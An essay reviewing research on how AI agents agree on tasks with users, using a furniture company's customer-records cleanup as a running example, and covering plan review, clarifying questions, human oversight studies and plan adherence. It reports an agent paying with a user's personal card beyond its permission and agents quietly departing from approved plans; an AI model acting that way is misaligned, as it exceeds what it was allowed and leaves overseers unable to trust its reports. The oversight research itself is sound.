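A user who gives an AI agent a task has much the same problem as a commander who has just issued an order. The agent may have misread the request, and the user may find out only from the result. To prevent this, the agent could always state its understanding of the task and its plan before it starts. Critics of that approach would prefer that the agent ask only when the request is unclear, or do any work it can undo and let the user correct the result.

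### "Clean up the old customer records"

Suppose the owner of a garden furniture company tells an agent, "Clean up the old customer records." The company changed its sales software two years ago, and the records it carried over are full of duplicates and misspelt addresses. The owner is about to post a catalogue and wants each household to get one copy. She doesn't tell the agent any of this. The agent can read, change and delete anything in the customer database.

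Its confirmation brief might be:

> You want me to remove customers who have not bought anything for three years, so that the database contains only active customers.

The owner spots two misreadings. By "old" she meant the records from the old software, and by "clean up" she meant correct them. The agent would have deleted the very people she hopes the catalogue will win back. She explains, and the agent looks through the records and gives a backbrief:

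> I found 340 pairs with the same surname and address among the records from the old software. I will keep the most recently changed record in each pair and delete the other. Then I will check the spelling of every address.

The purpose is now right, but the owner sees a problem with "delete the other". The older record often contains the customer's past orders, which she needs when somebody asks for a spare part. Moving those orders to the record being kept is an implied task. She also remembers a father and son who live together and have separate accounts. The confirmation brief could not have revealed either problem, because both concern the method.

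One mistake goes unnoticed in both briefs. The old software recorded customers' requests not to receive post in a column labelled "Flag 7", which the owner has never heard of and the agent doesn't mention. The agent moves the orders across as she asked but not the flags, so the catalogue goes to people who had told the company to stop writing to them.

### Stating the plan first

The owner spent perhaps two minutes on the briefs, but restoring several thousand deleted customers could have taken days. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, make the same argument about agents in general. A task may run from a few minutes to several hours, so it is much easier to settle a difference beforehand than to repair the result. They add that a plan can be wrong even when the request is clear. If a user asks for a charger for a Surface laptop, an agent might sensibly plan to search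 Amazon, but the user may know that only Microsoft's site officially sells it. A user who has seen the plan can also watch the agent less closely while it works.

Some products already work this way. Mozannar and colleagues mention OpenAI's Deep Research, which asks clarifying questions before browsing hundreds of web pages to write a report, and GitHub's Copilot Workspace, which gives programmers a plan they can edit. In Cocoa, a research prototype for scientific work, users can also assign each step of the plan to the agent or to themselves.

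Magentic-UI is a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. It asks a question if a request seems unclear, then writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in a message, and Magentic-UI doesn't carry out the plan until the user accepts it. Plans written as computer programs could describe more complicated procedures, but many users would not be able to read them.

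Mozannar and colleagues tested the value of a user's involvement by having a second language model play the user. They ran 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing, reading files and calculation. Working alone, Magentic-UI completed 30.3 percent of them. With a simulated user that had a human-written plan for each task, it completed 51.9 percent. But besides commenting on plans, the simulated user helped in the middle of the task when the agent got stuck, which happened in 10 percent of tasks, and supplied the final answer in the 18 percent where the agent failed to give one. Those answers alone could account for much of the gain. A fairer test of planning would let the simulated user correct the plan but give no help after that.

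Twelve people also tried the system for an hour each, with tasks such as ordering a pizza and working out whether a family would save money with annual aquarium passes. Seven edited plans before accepting them, usually to add a preference, and one found this easier than writing a plan from scratch. Five complained that the plans were wordy or crammed several things into one step. Nobody did the same tasks without a plan, so the study can't show whether planning saved time or prevented mistakes.

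In *SPEAR*, Long and Chilton (2026) argue more generally for making an agent's assumptions explicit. The title stands for specification, process, evaluation, adaptation and recalibration, on which they think people and agents have to keep reaching agreement as they work together. In their example of specification, a user at Columbia University asks for an "affordable and convenient" flight to a conference near Washington. The agent asks whether a flight from LaGuardia under $400, leaving between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., would suit. The user answers that Kennedy airport is fine if it saves at least $100. The user might never have thought to state that rule, but easily gave it in reply to a specific proposal.

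The user's correction in the same example may not suit later trips. If the agent saves the $100 rule, it may apply it when the user is short of time and would gladly pay extra to leave from the nearer airport. Long and Chilton suggest that the agent ask whether to keep the rule. Their position paper uses illustrations rather than experiments, so it gives good reasons for showing users the agent's assumptions but doesn't estimate how many errors this catches.

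Some researchers in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, would build the check into the goals of far more capable systems. Under this proposal, called "do what I mean and check", a system would aim to carry out instructions as the person meant them, and would consult that person before any step that was large or that they might not expect. If told to cut the cost of the catalogue, it would ask before dropping every overseas customer, even if that were the cheapest solution. Supporters argue that nobody would then have to write down human values completely and correctly in advance, because people could keep correcting the system as it became more powerful. But the check protects people only if the system reports its intentions honestly and can tell which steps would surprise them.

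### Asking only when the request is unclear

Most requests have one obvious reading. If the owner asks for last month's total sales, a confirmation brief wastes her time, and after twenty of them she will probably approve the next without reading it. An agent that asks only when it is unsure saves her attention for the requests that need it. In the example, the agent could have exposed its worst misreading by asking "Should I delete these records or correct them?", which the owner could have answered in two words.

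Dai and colleagues, whose figures on vague requests appeared earlier, also describe agreeing on a task as resolving uncertainty. They use a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of someone who has to act step by step without seeing everything that matters. The hidden part is the task the user has in mind and how much of it the user has put into words so far. The assistant sees only the conversation. At each turn, it can reply and perhaps learn more, or commit to a task and end the conversation.

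In the shopping test, a user who wants a toy excavator might begin by saying only that they need something to keep a boy busy. After each turn the researchers had the model rank 15 possible tasks, one of them correct. They scored the ranking as

r = 1 − (rank of the correct task − 1) / 14

and the whole conversation as 1.5 × r − 0.02 × T, where r comes from the final ranking and T is the number of turns. Moving the correct task up one place earns 1.5/14, or about 0.107, which just pays for five more turns. On this scale questions are cheap. A user in a hurry might price them much higher.

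For models that gave a confidence score to each candidate, the researchers also measured the remaining uncertainty as normalised entropy:

H = −(sum of p × ln p) / ln 15

where p is the share of confidence given to each candidate. H is 1 if all 15 seem equally likely and 0 if the model is certain. If a good question narrows 15 equally likely tasks to two, H falls from 1 to 0.26.

Some models hardly asked anything. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 committed to an answer after one or two turns on average, and its uncertainty barely fell. Asking more questions did not guarantee success. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, took between six and nine turns, and in the shopping test H fell by 0.29, which roughly halves the number of plausible candidates. Yet it chose the right product only about 15 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a random guess. In 53 percent of its conversations, it ended up wrong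 and more confident than the median.

That is a serious problem for an agent that asks only when it is unsure. Keysar and Henly's listeners were as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood, and an agent with the same flaw will not ask about the requests it has misread. The agent in the customer-records example might have been sure that "clean up" meant delete, but a routine confirmation brief would still have exposed the mistake.

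Models can improve at this. Dai and colleagues trained the same small model with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a score for each attempt. Its success rate in the shopping test rose from 15 to 24 percent, and confident mistakes fell from 53 to 19 percent of conversations. The model was wrong but uncertain more often than before, which is much better than being wrong and confident because an uncertain agent has a reason to ask. Dai and colleagues also list other attempts to teach models to ask better questions, such as judging a question by how the rest of the conversation goes.

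People asked better questions than the models did. They picked the right product in 48 percent of 50 shopping conversations about five products, in which the simulated users began with more explicit requests than in the main tests. On the same products, the best model reached 37 percent, a difference that could be due to chance, but the typical model reached only about 25 percent. When the researchers gave the models transcripts of the people's conversations, the typical model picked the right product 49.5 percent of the time, so it could evidently interpret a user's answers but had not asked for the right information. All the models scored between 81 and 88 percent when they had the full specification, so a user can't assume that an agent that is good at a job will find out which job the user wants. The researchers ran the models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and newer models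 may do considerably better.

An agent may also need to ask when it is sure what the user wants. In another of Long and Chilton's examples, an agent booking a conference flight finds that the company's payment account has expired. It pays with the user's personal card, which was saved on the booking page, and reports that all is set. The agent may be right that the user wants the flight, but it has treated permission to book as permission to choose who pays. No brief before the task would have exposed this problem, because it arose only at checkout. The agent needed to stop there and ask, much as Shattuck's company commanders had to think again when the situation reports arrived.

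### Acting first where work can be undone

An agent can copy the customer database, merge the 340 pairs in the copy and show the owner the result. She can open a few merged records and see that the orders are missing, which may be easier than noticing the problem in a plan. She may also discover that a fifth of the addresses belong to hotels and cafés that ought to get the trade catalogue instead. Long and Chilton observe that users may not know exactly what they want until they see what a system produces. If so, a detailed conversation at the start makes them answer questions before they are able to.

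Agents can also work so fast that planning together seems slow. In one test of everyday web tasks, Magentic-UI took a median of just under two minutes on the tasks it completed correctly, and a careful user might spend as long reading and editing the plan. Ten of the twelve people in the user study changed the plan while the agent was working, with mixed success, and Mozannar and colleagues concluded that neither people nor AI are likely to foresee every consideration. Soldiers cannot carry out an attack as a trial and let the commander revise the plan after seeing the result.

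Under the break-even formula for military briefs, q × d × L > c, the value of reading an agent's plan depends heavily on whether the work can be undone. Suppose the owner needs two minutes to read a plan and would catch half of all misreadings. If the agent is working on a copy, and the owner would lose ten minutes checking a wrong result and explaining again, the plan is worth reading only if the agent misreads more than four requests in ten. If it is working on the only copy, and a misreading would take 20 hours to repair, the plan is worth reading if the agent misreads more than one request in 300. These numbers are invented, but the two thresholds would remain far apart under most reasonable assumptions.

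In Magentic-UI, whether the agent needs the user's approval depends on the action. Its developers marked some actions, such as uploading a file, as always irreversible, and these need approval, while scrolling a page does not. A click could open a menu or make a purchase, so another language model decides whether the user should approve it. Six of the twelve users thought that approving an addition to a shopping basket was unnecessary, but people did want to approve payments.

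The weakness of acting first is that someone still has to inspect the result, which can take longer to check than a plan. The owner can read three sentences about merging records more easily than she can check 340 merged records. People may also settle for what they are given. One Magentic-UI user noticed that the system had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that this was probably good enough. Reversible work also often leads to an irreversible step. The owner could restore her database from the original at any time, but she couldn't take back catalogues she had already posted.

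### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version illustrated a misunderstood task with almost the same example as the customer records: a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. When a request was unclear, the model was to make a safe guess if it could, state its assumptions and ask questions as appropriate. It was also to assume that users wanted what an average, reasonable person would want, and so avoid trivial questions.

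For longer tasks, OpenAI wanted the user and the model to agree on a "scope of autonomy", covering what the model could do, what it could spend and when it had to stop and ask. In one example, a user tells the assistant to go ahead and book everything for a business trip to London. The assistant first restates the dates and the hotel area, and adds that it will assume non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000. The user had mentioned neither, so they can correct both guesses before the assistant spends any money. OpenAI also warned against asking users to confirm trivial actions, because they could get into the habit of approving everything.

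In another example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional e-mails. The assistant offers to list the newsletters first and to archive the e-mails instead of deleting them. It proposes a plan for the part that is hard to undo and makes the rest reversible, which suggests that the three approaches work better together than alone.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 because, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that a model should now state its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a supplier's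 bank details have changed. Cornelißen also notes that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model should also check when it thinks the user might regret a request on reflection. It may raise the point, but it should not privately decide what the user "really" wants and act on that. The agent that notices customers' requests not to receive post should therefore tell the owner about them, even though her instruction did not mention them. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI now lets users explicitly override the principle on limiting side effects, though the change may make little practical difference.

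Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. But OpenAI's rules also leave a lot to judgement, because the model has to decide what counts as unclear or expensive.

### How an agent differs from a subordinate

A company commander who gives a good backbrief has usually spent hours on the plan and would otherwise struggle to describe it so well. A language model can fluently paraphrase almost any request in seconds, even one it has misread, so fluency is little evidence that it has understood. The content can still reveal a mistake, as when the agent wrote that it would remove customers who had stopped buying. But a paraphrase that stays close to the user's own words, such as "I will clean up the old customer records", is no better than a readback.

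Because an agent can write with little effort, the user can ask for more than a commander could. She could have the agent give two readings of her request and explain how the results would differ, or answer ten of the "what would you do if ...?" questions a commander has no time for. But she has to read the answers. A battalion commander and his subordinates all give up time for a briefing, so they all have a reason to be brief. An agent has no such reason unless its developers or the user supply one. Mozannar and colleagues warn that editing plans may become too burdensome as the number of steps grows, and they suggest marking the steps that need the user's attention and letting her ignore the rest.

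An agent often has better information than a subordinate when it briefs. B Company's commander had to plan without seeing what was under the mill bridge, but the agent could search the whole database before proposing anything, which is how it knew there were 340 pairs. It could just as easily have listed every column it was about to discard. However, an agent may know much less than a subordinate about the organisation. A new employee would soon hear about the catalogue from colleagues, while the agent knew only what the owner had typed and what the database contained.

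An agent can also usually stop halfway and message the user, and the user can usually interrupt it. A company commander who meets something unexpected at night may have no working radio, so his superior has to settle as much as possible beforehand. Less depends on the first conversation with an agent, provided that it recognises when to stop and somebody is there to answer. Magentic-UI's developers told it to ask the user for help only after its own attempts had failed, but five of the twelve users wanted it to ask more questions when a task was vague. One said it should have asked about the budget and whether the user was vegan before recommending restaurants.

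The most awkward difference is that the person checking an agent's plan often knows less about the work than the agent does. A battalion commander has generally commanded a company and can recognise a bad plan for one, whereas many people use agents because they cannot do the work themselves. The furniture company's owner can judge a confirmation brief better than anyone, because she knows why she wants the records cleaned up, but she is a poor judge of a backbrief about matching rules and database columns. The agent can help by describing its plan in terms of consequences she would recognise. She could have approved "discard unused columns, including Flag 7" without hesitation, but she would probably have objected to "212 people who asked for no post will get a catalogue".

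## Do people notice the errors in an agent's plan?

The person approving an agent's plan can miss a mistake that is plainly visible in it. Air traffic controllers caught most readback errors, but they only had to compare a few details with what they had just said. Someone reading an agent's plan has to compare it with what they want and how the work should be done, which they may never have put into words. Researchers have tested how well people do this by giving them plans with known faults.

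### Good and bad plans, equally trusted

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people recruited online did six everyday tasks with an agent in a simulated environment. For each task, the agent wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into a single action, such as a bank transfer. The participants were in four groups of roughly 60. One group could edit the plan by rewriting, adding, deleting or splitting steps. Another could intervene during execution, where they saw each action before it ran and could approve it, comment on it or replace it. The third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and earned a five-pence bonus for every good plan and every correct result.

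The researchers scored the plans from 1 to 5, where 5 meant a plan covered the whole request with all the necessary details. They chose three tasks that people in a pilot study had considered risky (the first three in the table) and three that seemed less risky. All the risky tasks began with flawed plans and all the others with good ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of risk from that of a bad plan.

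| Task | Plan score before editing | Plan score after editing | Correct results: could do neither | Could edit the plan | Could step in | Could do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | 2 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Paying off a credit card | 3 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Booking a television repair | 3 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Setting alarms | 5 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
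| Booking return flights | 5 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Planning a week in Japan | 5 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The average success rates did not differ significantly. Stepping in helped most with the trip to Japan, where the plan was good but the agent usually picked an itinerary that did not match the request.

More worryingly, the 127 people who could not edit the plans trusted the flawed ones about as often as the good ones, roughly 87 percent of the time. Some of that trust was reasonable, because the flawed credit card plan still led to the right result in most cases. But about five in six of the 127 also trusted the plan for the currency trades, which never led to the right result unless somebody edited it.

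Being able to edit a plan did not help people judge which plans to trust. In all four groups, their trust matched the quality of the plan about half the time. Those who could edit reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and they were less confident in the plans in general.

### Why the plans misled people

Every plan was numbered and covered most of what the user had asked for. A reader who checked the currency plan against the request would have found both trades in it, but they shared one step. This agent could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped a trade. Participants had learned this rule in a short tutorial, but they were new to the agent, and the step made sense as ordinary English. He and colleagues suggest showing the action the agent expects to take beside each step, which would have made the missing trade visible, though they have not tested the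 idea.

One participant found the planning hard and mostly left the default plans alone because "they looked fine". People with more previous experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the final result was correct.

Editing also damaged good plans. Part of the fall in scores was inevitable, since a plan that already scores 5 cannot score higher, but the success rate for setting alarms also fell. Deletion is a likely cause. Participants deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times, and some complained that the plans were far too detailed. A line that repeats a date or an account number looks like clutter to a reader, but the agent relied on those lines to fill in its actions.

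The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. A current agent would make far fewer mistakes in tasks like these, so the success rates are out of date. The readers have not changed as much, and a later experiment suggests that they still need help. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, each with an AI's plan and draft. The researchers deliberately put a wrong step in one plan, left a step out of another and added irrelevant steps to a third. These faults carried over into the drafts.

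After a first look at the plan, participants either clicked "Proceed" or had to answer questions about it. One group picked a step and said what the AI must have assumed in choosing it. Another picked the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises. Naming an assumption reduced reliance on faulty work the most, and it did not add to participants' mental load. Doing both exercises had no clear advantage and may have been worse. Participants thought it more helpful to consider what would happen if a step failed or changed, so users' preferences are a poor guide to which check works.

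This does not count against the "what would you do if ...?" questions that Shattuck and Woods recommend to commanders, because the subordinate has to answer those and the commander learns something new from the reply. In the experiment, users had to imagine the answer alone. They also had a finished draft in front of them, so the experiment doesn't show how well the exercise would work before the agent starts.

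### How often to check

Users can check an agent's work at several points during a task as well as at the start. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking a trip. The participants typically looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake. They told the agent how to correct it, then waited while it redid everything from that point. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

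The researchers built a model of this pattern from the time each stage takes and the chance that the agent gets each step right. The model works backwards from the last step to find the set of checks that gives the shortest expected total time. Unlike the break-even formula for briefs, it also counts the work the agent builds on a mistake.

A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, and everything from the first mistake onwards is wasted. A run of n steps before a check will then contain, on average,

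W = n − (p + p² + … + pⁿ)

wasted steps, because the agent's k-th step is sound only if all k steps so far have been right, which has probability pᵏ. In the researchers' shopping task, the agent took eight steps, each with an 87.5 percent chance of success, and needed 20 seconds to redo a step. With one check at the end, W is 3.4 steps, or 68 seconds of redoing. If the user also checks halfway, each run of four steps wastes 1.1 on average, which makes 44 seconds in all. The extra check saves 24 seconds of redoing, before counting the time saved in hunting for the mistake. If the agent got 99 percent of its steps right, the same check would save only three seconds. (These sums leave out any mistakes in the redone steps.)

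Zhou and colleagues then tested the full model on 48 people, using a simulated agent so they could choose where it made mistakes. Each person filled an online shopping basket, edited an image and supervised a game of Overcooked, in which players prepare meals. Participants did each kind of task once with checks where the model put them and once with a single check at the end. The model's checks cut the average time by 13.5 percent, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. Each check also took 38 percent less time, because people had fewer steps to review.

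Nearly all the time saved came from trials in which the agent made a mistake early. In those trials, the extra checks cut task time by about 29 percent. They cut it by about 2 percent when the mistake came in the middle, and increased it by 4.5 percent when the mistake came late. This indirectly supports checking the plan, since that is the earliest point at which anyone can catch a mistake, but the experiment did not include a plan review. Six of each person's seven trials contained a mistake, so the overall saving would be smaller for an agent that rarely makes them.

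The model also assumes that users recognise a mistake whenever they check. The first eight participants failed to identify an error in five of their 40 trials. In two of these, the agent had booked a hotel that cost slightly more than another but had better transport, and it was hard to say whether that was a mistake. A missed mistake does more harm than the lost time suggests, because once a user has approved a step, the model treats everything before it as correct and the user has no reason to look there again.

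### Listing the decisions

Users may also miss mistakes because they don't know which parts of a plan to question. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes PISTA, a Microsoft Excel agent designed to help with this. Before it starts work, PISTA shows an outline of its plan and a list of decisions the user may want to make, such as how to treat missing values. The user can rewrite these, remove them or add others. PISTA then pauses at each step that changes the data or affects later steps, to explain the change and show the formula and the cells it uses. The user can correct that step alone, or try an alternative while keeping the original version.

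In the customer-records example, such a list might have included the question "Should we keep or discard columns that have no equivalent in the new software?" The owner still wouldn't have known what Flag 7 meant, but she would have had a reason to ask. However, users may pay even less attention to any decision the agent leaves off the list.

Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, did one financial task with PISTA and another with the same agent without these features. They found an average of 2.12 problems per session with PISTA and 1.75 without it. The count includes problems that PISTA pointed out, and with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance. They completed 53 percent of the subtasks with PISTA and 50 percent without it.

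PISTA did improve people's understanding. When they explained afterwards what the agent had done and why, they made 4.38 relevant points on average, compared with 2.94 after using the ordinary agent. Several participants said the list of decisions had drawn their attention to discrepancies they would otherwise have missed, although only nine of the 16 used it. But one participant trusted PISTA more and therefore "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". A clearer plan can make people check less, which may be one reason better understanding did not lead to clearly better spreadsheets. Participants got all of PISTA's features together, so the study could not measure the list's effect separately.

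### Reading approval rates

In everyday use, nobody plants errors for people to find, so developers can usually report only how often people approve what an agent proposes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97 percent of its requests to carry out individual actions but reject 39 percent of its plans.

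The 97 percent approval rate may reflect inattention, but it is impossible to tell without knowing how many requests deserved rejection. Suppose that three requests in every hundred are harmful. A perfectly attentive user would reject those three and approve the other 97. A user who rejected three at random would also approve 97, but would nearly always let all the harmful ones through. The 39 percent suggests that people engage more with plans than with single actions, but they may reject a plan because they have thought of something better, not because they have found a fault.

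People may also be checking the agent's work at another point. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits for the agent in advance, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the result afterwards. Someone who intends to read the finished code carefully can reasonably approve the earlier steps at a glance.

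Users' habits change with experience in a way that fits this explanation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to stepping in when something looks wrong. But interruptions don't prove that users catch the important errors. Some users interrupted because the agent was slow or because they had already got enough help.

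Evidence from code review is less reassuring. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of finished code from several AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the reviewers' earliest reviews to 42.4 percent in their latest, while comments per review fell by 22 percent. The submissions did not get smaller, and approval of code written by people fell over the same months.

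Yu and colleagues think reviewers were probably getting used to approving, because people who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting as thoroughly as before. But comments reflect the faults reviewers find as well as the effort they make. If the agents' code improved, careful reviewers would have had less to comment on and more to approve. The researchers had no measure of the code's quality and acknowledge that they cannot rule out such an improvement.

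Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and, once in each session, replaced a routine request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so these two rates compare different people, and the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who click fastest. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most of these requests with an automatic check. Even with these limitations, 13.6 percent is very low for an error that was meant to be obvious.

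In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a survey of software practitioners, 42.1 percent said they sometimes skim or skip an agent's reasoning because they are tired, short of time or overloaded with information. About 31 percent review the agent's changes step by step. One interviewee described almost giving up on review near a deadline.

### Plans that are easier to check

The best-supported improvement is to make the user state an assumption behind the plan before approving it. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with planted errors and a comparison group, and it takes the user little effort. If an agent proposed to delete the older record in each pair, it could ask the furniture company's owner what the plan must assume about those records. She would have a fair chance of answering that the plan assumes they contain nothing she needs.

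There is weaker evidence that setting out the decisions separately, or showing the formula behind a change, helps people notice errors. People who used PISTA found its changes easier to identify and could explain them better, but they did not clearly catch more errors. Zhou and colleagues found that dividing the work into short stretches makes each check quicker, but they did not measure how many mistakes people overlooked.

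It is harder to decide how much detail a plan should show. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which studied people using Magentic-UI, found that users were prone to error when shown long displays of the agent's steps. A shorter plan is easier to read but can hide the mistake. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single action. "Pay the supplier" is a correct step even if the agent is about to use the wrong account number. PISTA's first testers complained both when the steps were too small and when each contained too much, so its developers grouped the routine operations and added stops only for changes to the data or choices that affected later steps. The owner of the furniture company could read a plan like that in a minute, and one of its stops would be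 the merging of 340 pairs of records.

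## Does an agent carry out the plan it stated?

When the owner of the garden furniture company read the agent's plan, she told it to keep her customers' past orders. Her correction does no good if the agent agrees to it and then deletes the orders anyway. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) found 6,623 complaints about agents' conduct in Reddit posts. In 11.5 percent of them, users said the agent had departed from what they expected it to do, such as follow an agreed plan. The researchers paraphrase one complaint as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else."

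Plan adherence is the degree to which an agent's actions carry out the plan it stated, and measuring it requires a record of both the plan and the actions. The share of complaints that were about agents not following instructions or plans fell from 31 percent in January 2025 to 21 percent in June 2026, perhaps because agents improved, though complaint counts don't reliably show how often a problem occurs. People post about what annoys them, and the counts were unrelated to how often 73 experienced users said they had run into each problem.

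### When the plan is only text

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) compared agents' plans with their actions on four sets of test tasks: household chores in a simulated home (ALFWorld), tasks on websites (Mind2Web and WebArena), and fixing real bugs in open-source software (SWE-bench Verified). The model first wrote a plan, then worked in an ordinary agent loop of thinking, taking one action and seeing the result. The plan was in its prompt, but nothing else required it to follow the plan.

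A program then set aside any text in the plan that did not call for action and looked for an action that matched each remaining step. The agent kept its plan only if it carried out all of these steps in the stated order, though it could take other actions as well. In one chore, the agent planned to take a mug from a countertop, wash it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. It visited two countertops before it found the mug but did the rest in order, so it kept its plan. If it had forgotten to wash the mug, it would have broken the plan.

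The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent kept its plan. Each range gives the lowest and highest percentages among three models.

| Test tasks | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27 | 53–92 | 37–50 | 5–21 | 0–1 |
| Mind2Web | 28–45 | 62–73 | 25–39 | 13–31 | 9–13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25 | 33–48 | 13–26 | 4–16 | 6–21 |
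| WebArena | 42–68 | 66–85 | 59–69 | 40–64 | 18–52 |

(In their abstract, Oota and colleagues give 22 to 45 percent for the first three sets together, but their detailed results for SWE-bench are lower.)

Longer plans were bound to do worse under an all-or-nothing rule. If an agent carries out each step in its proper place with probability 0.8, independently of the other steps, it will carry out a whole plan of *n* steps with probability 0.8ⁿ, which is 51 percent for three steps, 26 percent for six and 11 percent for ten. The Mind2Web figures fall at roughly this rate. The ALFWorld figures fall faster, perhaps because longer plans tended to be for harder chores, or because the agents ran out of the 24 actions they had for each task.

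A user who has corrected one step cares mostly about that step. On the same assumption, the agent would carry out the correction 80 percent of the time, even though it kept to a whole six-step plan only a quarter of the time. In the break-even formula for briefs, this multiplies the saving by 0.8. For the furniture company's owner, reading the plan was worthwhile if the agent misread at least one request in 300, and that threshold now rises to one in 240. So an agent with these poor scores could still be worth correcting. The 80 percent figure may be too high, though, because a correction often goes against what the model would have done by itself.

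The scores are also rough. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on only 71, and the program agreed with each of them about as well as they did with each other. The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, three open models much weaker than the strongest available in September 2026. Stronger models may follow their plans more closely.

### Building the plan into the program

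Oota and colleagues then tried having a program, instead of the model, control the order of work. The model chose one of four kinds of plan, and the program ran it. With a fixed plan, the program gave the model one step at a time and never changed the list. With a sequential plan, the model could revise the remaining steps after each result. A hierarchical plan divided the task into subgoals and gave each to a separate worker. With a search plan, the model wrote up to four alternatives, ran each from a fresh start and used a judge (another call to a language model) to pick the best result.

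The best of these did much better than the ordinary loop. DeepSeek's success rate rose from 48 to 92 percent on ALFWorld with search plans, and from 36 to 44 percent on SWE-bench with hierarchical plans. The 92 percent is inflated because search gave the agent about three attempts at each chore. But hierarchical plans reached 84 percent in one attempt, while the ordinary loop reached only 53 percent with three attempts and the same judge picking the best. An agent would need a separate copy of a real customer database for each attempt to use search on it safely.

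The researchers found the best kind of plan for each set of tasks by trying all four. When DeepSeek had to choose the kind of plan itself, it succeeded on 72 percent of the chores and did no better on WebArena than in the ordinary loop.

Merely holding DeepSeek to a fixed list helped little, raising its success rate from 48 to 56 percent on ALFWorld and from 36 to 37 percent on SWE-bench. Gemma did much worse than DeepSeek in the ordinary loop but gained far more from the list, rising from 15 to 52 percent on ALFWorld and from 13 to 25 percent on SWE-bench. Strict enforcement may therefore matter less as models improve, though three models are too few to be sure.

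The program could keep the steps in order but could not make the agent finish them. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek completed only 16 percent of the steps in its hierarchical plans and Qwen only 27 percent, and they almost never finished a whole plan. Yet both fixed more bugs with these plans than with any other kind, which means many of the planned steps cannot have been essential.

A user who approves a plan because it reads well learns little about whether the agent will succeed. A language model scored each ALFWorld plan from 0 to 3 without seeing what happened next. DeepSeek's plans for the ordinary loop averaged 2.84, as high as any, but led to success less than half the time. The correlation between score and success did not exceed 0.18 for any kind of plan.

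### Eight versions of one plan

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), the other large study, analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a system in which a language model fixes software bugs. The researchers wrote the plan themselves, so the results show how well agents follow someone else's plan. An agent also has to do this after a user rewrites its plan.

The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and check the patch with tests. In other versions, the researchers removed the whole plan, left out the reproduction phase, left out the final check, added runs of the project's existing tests, added a summary of the changes, or moved reproduction after the patch. In the eighth version, they repeated the standard plan to the agent every five steps.

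They scored compliance as

compliance = (C × O × F)^(1/3)

where C is the share of planned phases that occurred at least once. O is the largest number of phases that first occurred in the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases. F is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases that the agent either planned or performed, so it falls when the agent adds something.

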